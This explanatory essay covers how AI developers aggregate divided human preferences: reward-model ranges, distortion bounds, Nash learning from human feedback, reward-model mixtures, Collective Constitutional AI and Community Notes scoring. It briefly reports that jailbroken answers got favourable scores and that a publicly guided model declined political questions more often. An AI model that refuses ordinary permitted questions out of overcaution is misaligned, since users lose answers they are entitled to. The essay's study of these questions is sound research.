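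Suppose, in this example, that the wealthier 80% of users score an answer without the grants 0.1 higher than one with them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the poorer 20% score the answer with them a full point higher. Nobody's choices are perfectly consistent, so suppose also that each person's odds of choosing the answer they prefer are e raised to the power of five times the difference in scores. The wealthier users then choose the answer without the grants only 62% of the time, while the poorer users choose the other one 99% of the time. Overall, the two answers almost exactly tie, so which one the trained model favors depends on the base model, even though mentioning the grants would raise the average score by 0.12.

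Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the range was wide where the two standards conflicted. Judging answers by the low end of the range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that users had tricked a chatbot into giving. The main lesson, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), is that disagreement is part of what a model should learn. But using the low end also gives one side extra weight. When half the raters want help with the chemistry experiment and half want a refusal, it favours whichever answer has the higher low-end score, and a developer should have a reason for wanting that.

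Developers could also collect more information. The survey cites results showing that one comparison per rater can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opponents, but two comparisons can, under fairly mild conditions. The time people take to choose may also help. *MixDPO* (2026) builds differences in preference strength into training, and notes that earlier methods for diverse preferences generally assumed that everyone's were equally strong.

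Gölz and colleagues calculate how much could be lost without this information. They define a method's **distortion** as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average score to the average score under the method. If people choose as in the Pell Grant example and each makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, so any method can leave users with only about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had.

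The worst case is worse when people choose more consistently, because inconsistency reveals how strongly they feel. Suppose 55 raters score the edgy joke 1 and the mild joke 0.9, while the other 45 score the edgy joke 0 and the mild joke 1. If everyone always chose their favourite, the edgy joke would win 55–45. If they chose as inconsistently as the college applicants, the edgy joke's fans would pick the mild joke 38% of the time, and the mild joke would win 65–35.

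A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible distortion. It trains a model against versions of itself to produce answers that people prefer to its opponent's, without giving each answer a score. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat on average. For highly consistent users, the standard method's distortion is at least about twice as large, even without the penalty for moving away from the base model. With the penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially as users become more consistent, or have no limit if the developer chooses the pairs of answers badly.

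Nash learning also makes the dull remark irrelevant in the joke example. If raters always choose their favourite, the trained model tells the edgy joke, which beats both alternatives 55–45. If majority preferences form a cycle, the model randomises among several answers. But if raters are evenly split between two answers, no mixture of the two beats any other, so even with this better aggregation method, the penalty keeps the model's odds of giving each one the same as the base model's.

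### Six ways to answer one divided question

Suppose half of a model's users want their country to go fast on AI development and half want it to pause, and they ask the model whether it should pause. Each camp gives a score of 1 to an answer that argues for its own side, 0.7 to a clear account of both sides' best arguments, 0.4 to a vague compromise, and 0 to an answer that argues for the other side. The base model argues for going fast 70% of the time and for a pause 30% of the time.

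| What the developer does | Pro-acceleration camp's score | Pro-caution camp's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one reward model on the two one-sided answers | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Has the model give the vague compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixes the one-sided answers equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximises the worse-off camp's score, using only one-sided answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trains a separate model for each camp | 1 | 1 |
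| Has the model explain both views | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, each person's preferences are a list of weights on the features of an answer. If two people's weights are exact opposites, every average weight is zero and all answers score the same, so the compromise in the second row doesn't come from averaging the camps' preferences. A method can choose a compromise only if it is among the options and people like it.

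A mixture of reward models gives each camp a share of the answers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the raters. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, models with about 60% of the total weight should score it higher. When raters are evenly divided, a single reward model has a squared error of 0.25 because it can only rank one answer higher, while two equally weighted, opposed models have no error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of raters. They also show how to remove extreme models without losing much accuracy.

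With such a set of reward models, a developer can show users several answers, combine them into one statement, let each user choose a viewpoint, or pick a model at random for each request. Random choice suits stories and pictures, where variety is welcome. It is less suitable for political questions, because two people who ask the same thing may get contradictory advice without knowing that the other answer was just as likely.

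Existing models' answers often vary less than people's do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and asked each model for 60 sets of answers. People in an earlier study chose against the majority 17% of the time, whereas the models did so 0.2% to 6% of the time. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when that was an option. The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because a single person who answered 60 times might be as consistent as a model. But millions of people may consult the same model, so its consistency can remove disagreement that would exist if they consulted different people.

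Maximising the worse-off camp's score produces the same even mixture here, but it doesn't account for the camps' sizes. If 99% of users wanted to go fast and 1% wanted a pause, a model trained this way would argue for each side half the time, whereas one trained to mix views proportionally would argue for a pause 1% of the time. The rule also requires scores that are comparable across camps, and a camp could get more of what it wants by exaggerating its dissatisfaction.

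Separate models let both camps have what they want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that needs only one comparison per user. It works even if users belong to several overlapping groups, so long as the developer lists the groups in advance and can tell who belongs to each. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees, the fixed mixture that was best for the worst-served group served that group 8% better than the new method did, and 28% better than ordinary Nash learning did.

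Coffee is an easy case because nobody minds what other people drink. In the chemistry case, the raters who want the model to refuse are mostly worried about what other people will do with the help, so a model that refuses only those raters doesn't address their worry. With separate models, each of the two AI camps would also hear what it already believes. Even the scores of 1 in the table are a doubtful measure of success if a user would have been better off hearing the other side.

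The account of both views does well partly because the example gives it a score of 0.7. If its score were 0.45, each camp would prefer an even chance of hearing its own side. But the scores leave out the fact that people who read both arguments can work out why they disagree. If one camp puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%, an account that shows this is more useful than a mixture or a compromise.

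### Keeping only what both camps accept

Developers can also ask the public for written principles instead of judgments about individual answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, did this with a sample of 1,002 American adults chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275.

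Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates. If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other agree, the score is 0.09, and the opposite statement will probably score about the same. As in the Nash bargaining solution, multiplying lets either group keep a proposal's score low.

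Statements needed a score of at least 0.723, which means about 85% agreement if both groups like a statement equally. The researchers chose this threshold to produce 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the principles Anthropic had written itself. They didn't derive it from any theory of consensus.

The scoring gives each group equal influence, whatever its size. One group had about 700 members and the other about 390. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one accepted a statement, it would have about 86% support overall but score only 0.6, so the researchers would drop it. The number of groups also affects the score, since five groups that each agreed at 90% would produce only 0.59.

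Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same experiment, gives an example of what this removes. One statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so neither became a principle. The two sides cancelled because each group could block the other's statement, not because equal numbers of people had voted each way.

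Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, applies a similar idea to ratings. Its published algorithm models each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's tendency to rate generously, the note's quality, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. It estimates all of these from the ratings, and X shows a note as helpful only if the note's quality score is high enough.

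In a simplified case, two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average rating is 0.5. If everyone in one camp rates a note 1 and everyone in the other rates it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 fits every rating and the quality score is 0, even if the first camp supplies 90% of the ratings. A note that averages 0.8 in both camps has a quality score of 0.3. The two camps' opposed ratings therefore cancel regardless of how many raters each has, which makes it hard for a large camp to win by turning out more raters. But an accurate note may never appear if one camp dislikes its content.

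Most statements in the Polis experiment were much less divisive than AI policy. The median score was 0.70, and the researchers found that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. About half the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical models, one on each set of principles. The models performed about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents these results as pointing towards a more democratic way to align AI. The results show that public input needn't make a model worse, but they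 are weaker evidence about opposed values, because the procedure removed the statements on which the groups were most opposed.

### Blandness and the developer's default

A model trained only on what everybody accepts may be unable to give useful answers about what people dispute. The experiment provides some evidence of this. The publicly guided model declined to answer political questions more often than the other model, and its answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

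However, Huang and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to principles about impartiality, which both groups had supported, rather than to the removal of divisive statements. The same model was more direct about evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. People who disagree about politics may still agree about how a model should handle their disagreement. The public's principles included one favouring balanced information that reflects all sides, which a model can follow by explaining the dispute instead of refusing to discuss it.

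Developers' published rules take much the same approach. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude models should by default avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral language, and give the best case for most viewpoints on request. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models were to describe significant views fairly, giving more attention to those with better evidence. On moral questions, they were generally to give context without taking sides, except on clear wrongs such as violations of fundamental human rights. Under either set of rules, someone still has to decide which questions are open, and a developer who treats the safety of faster AI development as settled, in either direction, has already taken a side.

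The worry about defaults is harder to answer. The principles about liberty and the common good both disappeared, but users will still ask questions on which the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and say that choosing them needs much more human input. Anthropic's post reports that both models' answers to opinion surveys were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives', by about the same amount. Replacing the company's principles with the public's didn't remove this lean, which may have come from the training text or other parts of training that the models shared.

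The developer could reply that every model needs some default and that a slight lean is better than letting one camp write the rules. That is a reasonable defence of a default that the developer has measured and made public, but not of one that nobody has examined. The developer could test the trained model on the disputes that the procedure removed, publish how often the model favours each side, and correct any lean that the developer can't justify. It could also ask both groups to vote on whether the model should explain the dispute, decline to answer, or follow the user's own values, since two groups that disagree about liberty might well agree on that.

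Explaining both views works only when the user wants just a written answer. If a user asks an AI agent to order chemicals and run a risky experiment, the agent has to do so or refuse, and giving a balanced summary instead amounts to refusing. If raters were evenly divided, training would leave the agent as likely to comply as the base model was, even though nobody had decided that this likelihood was safe or fair.
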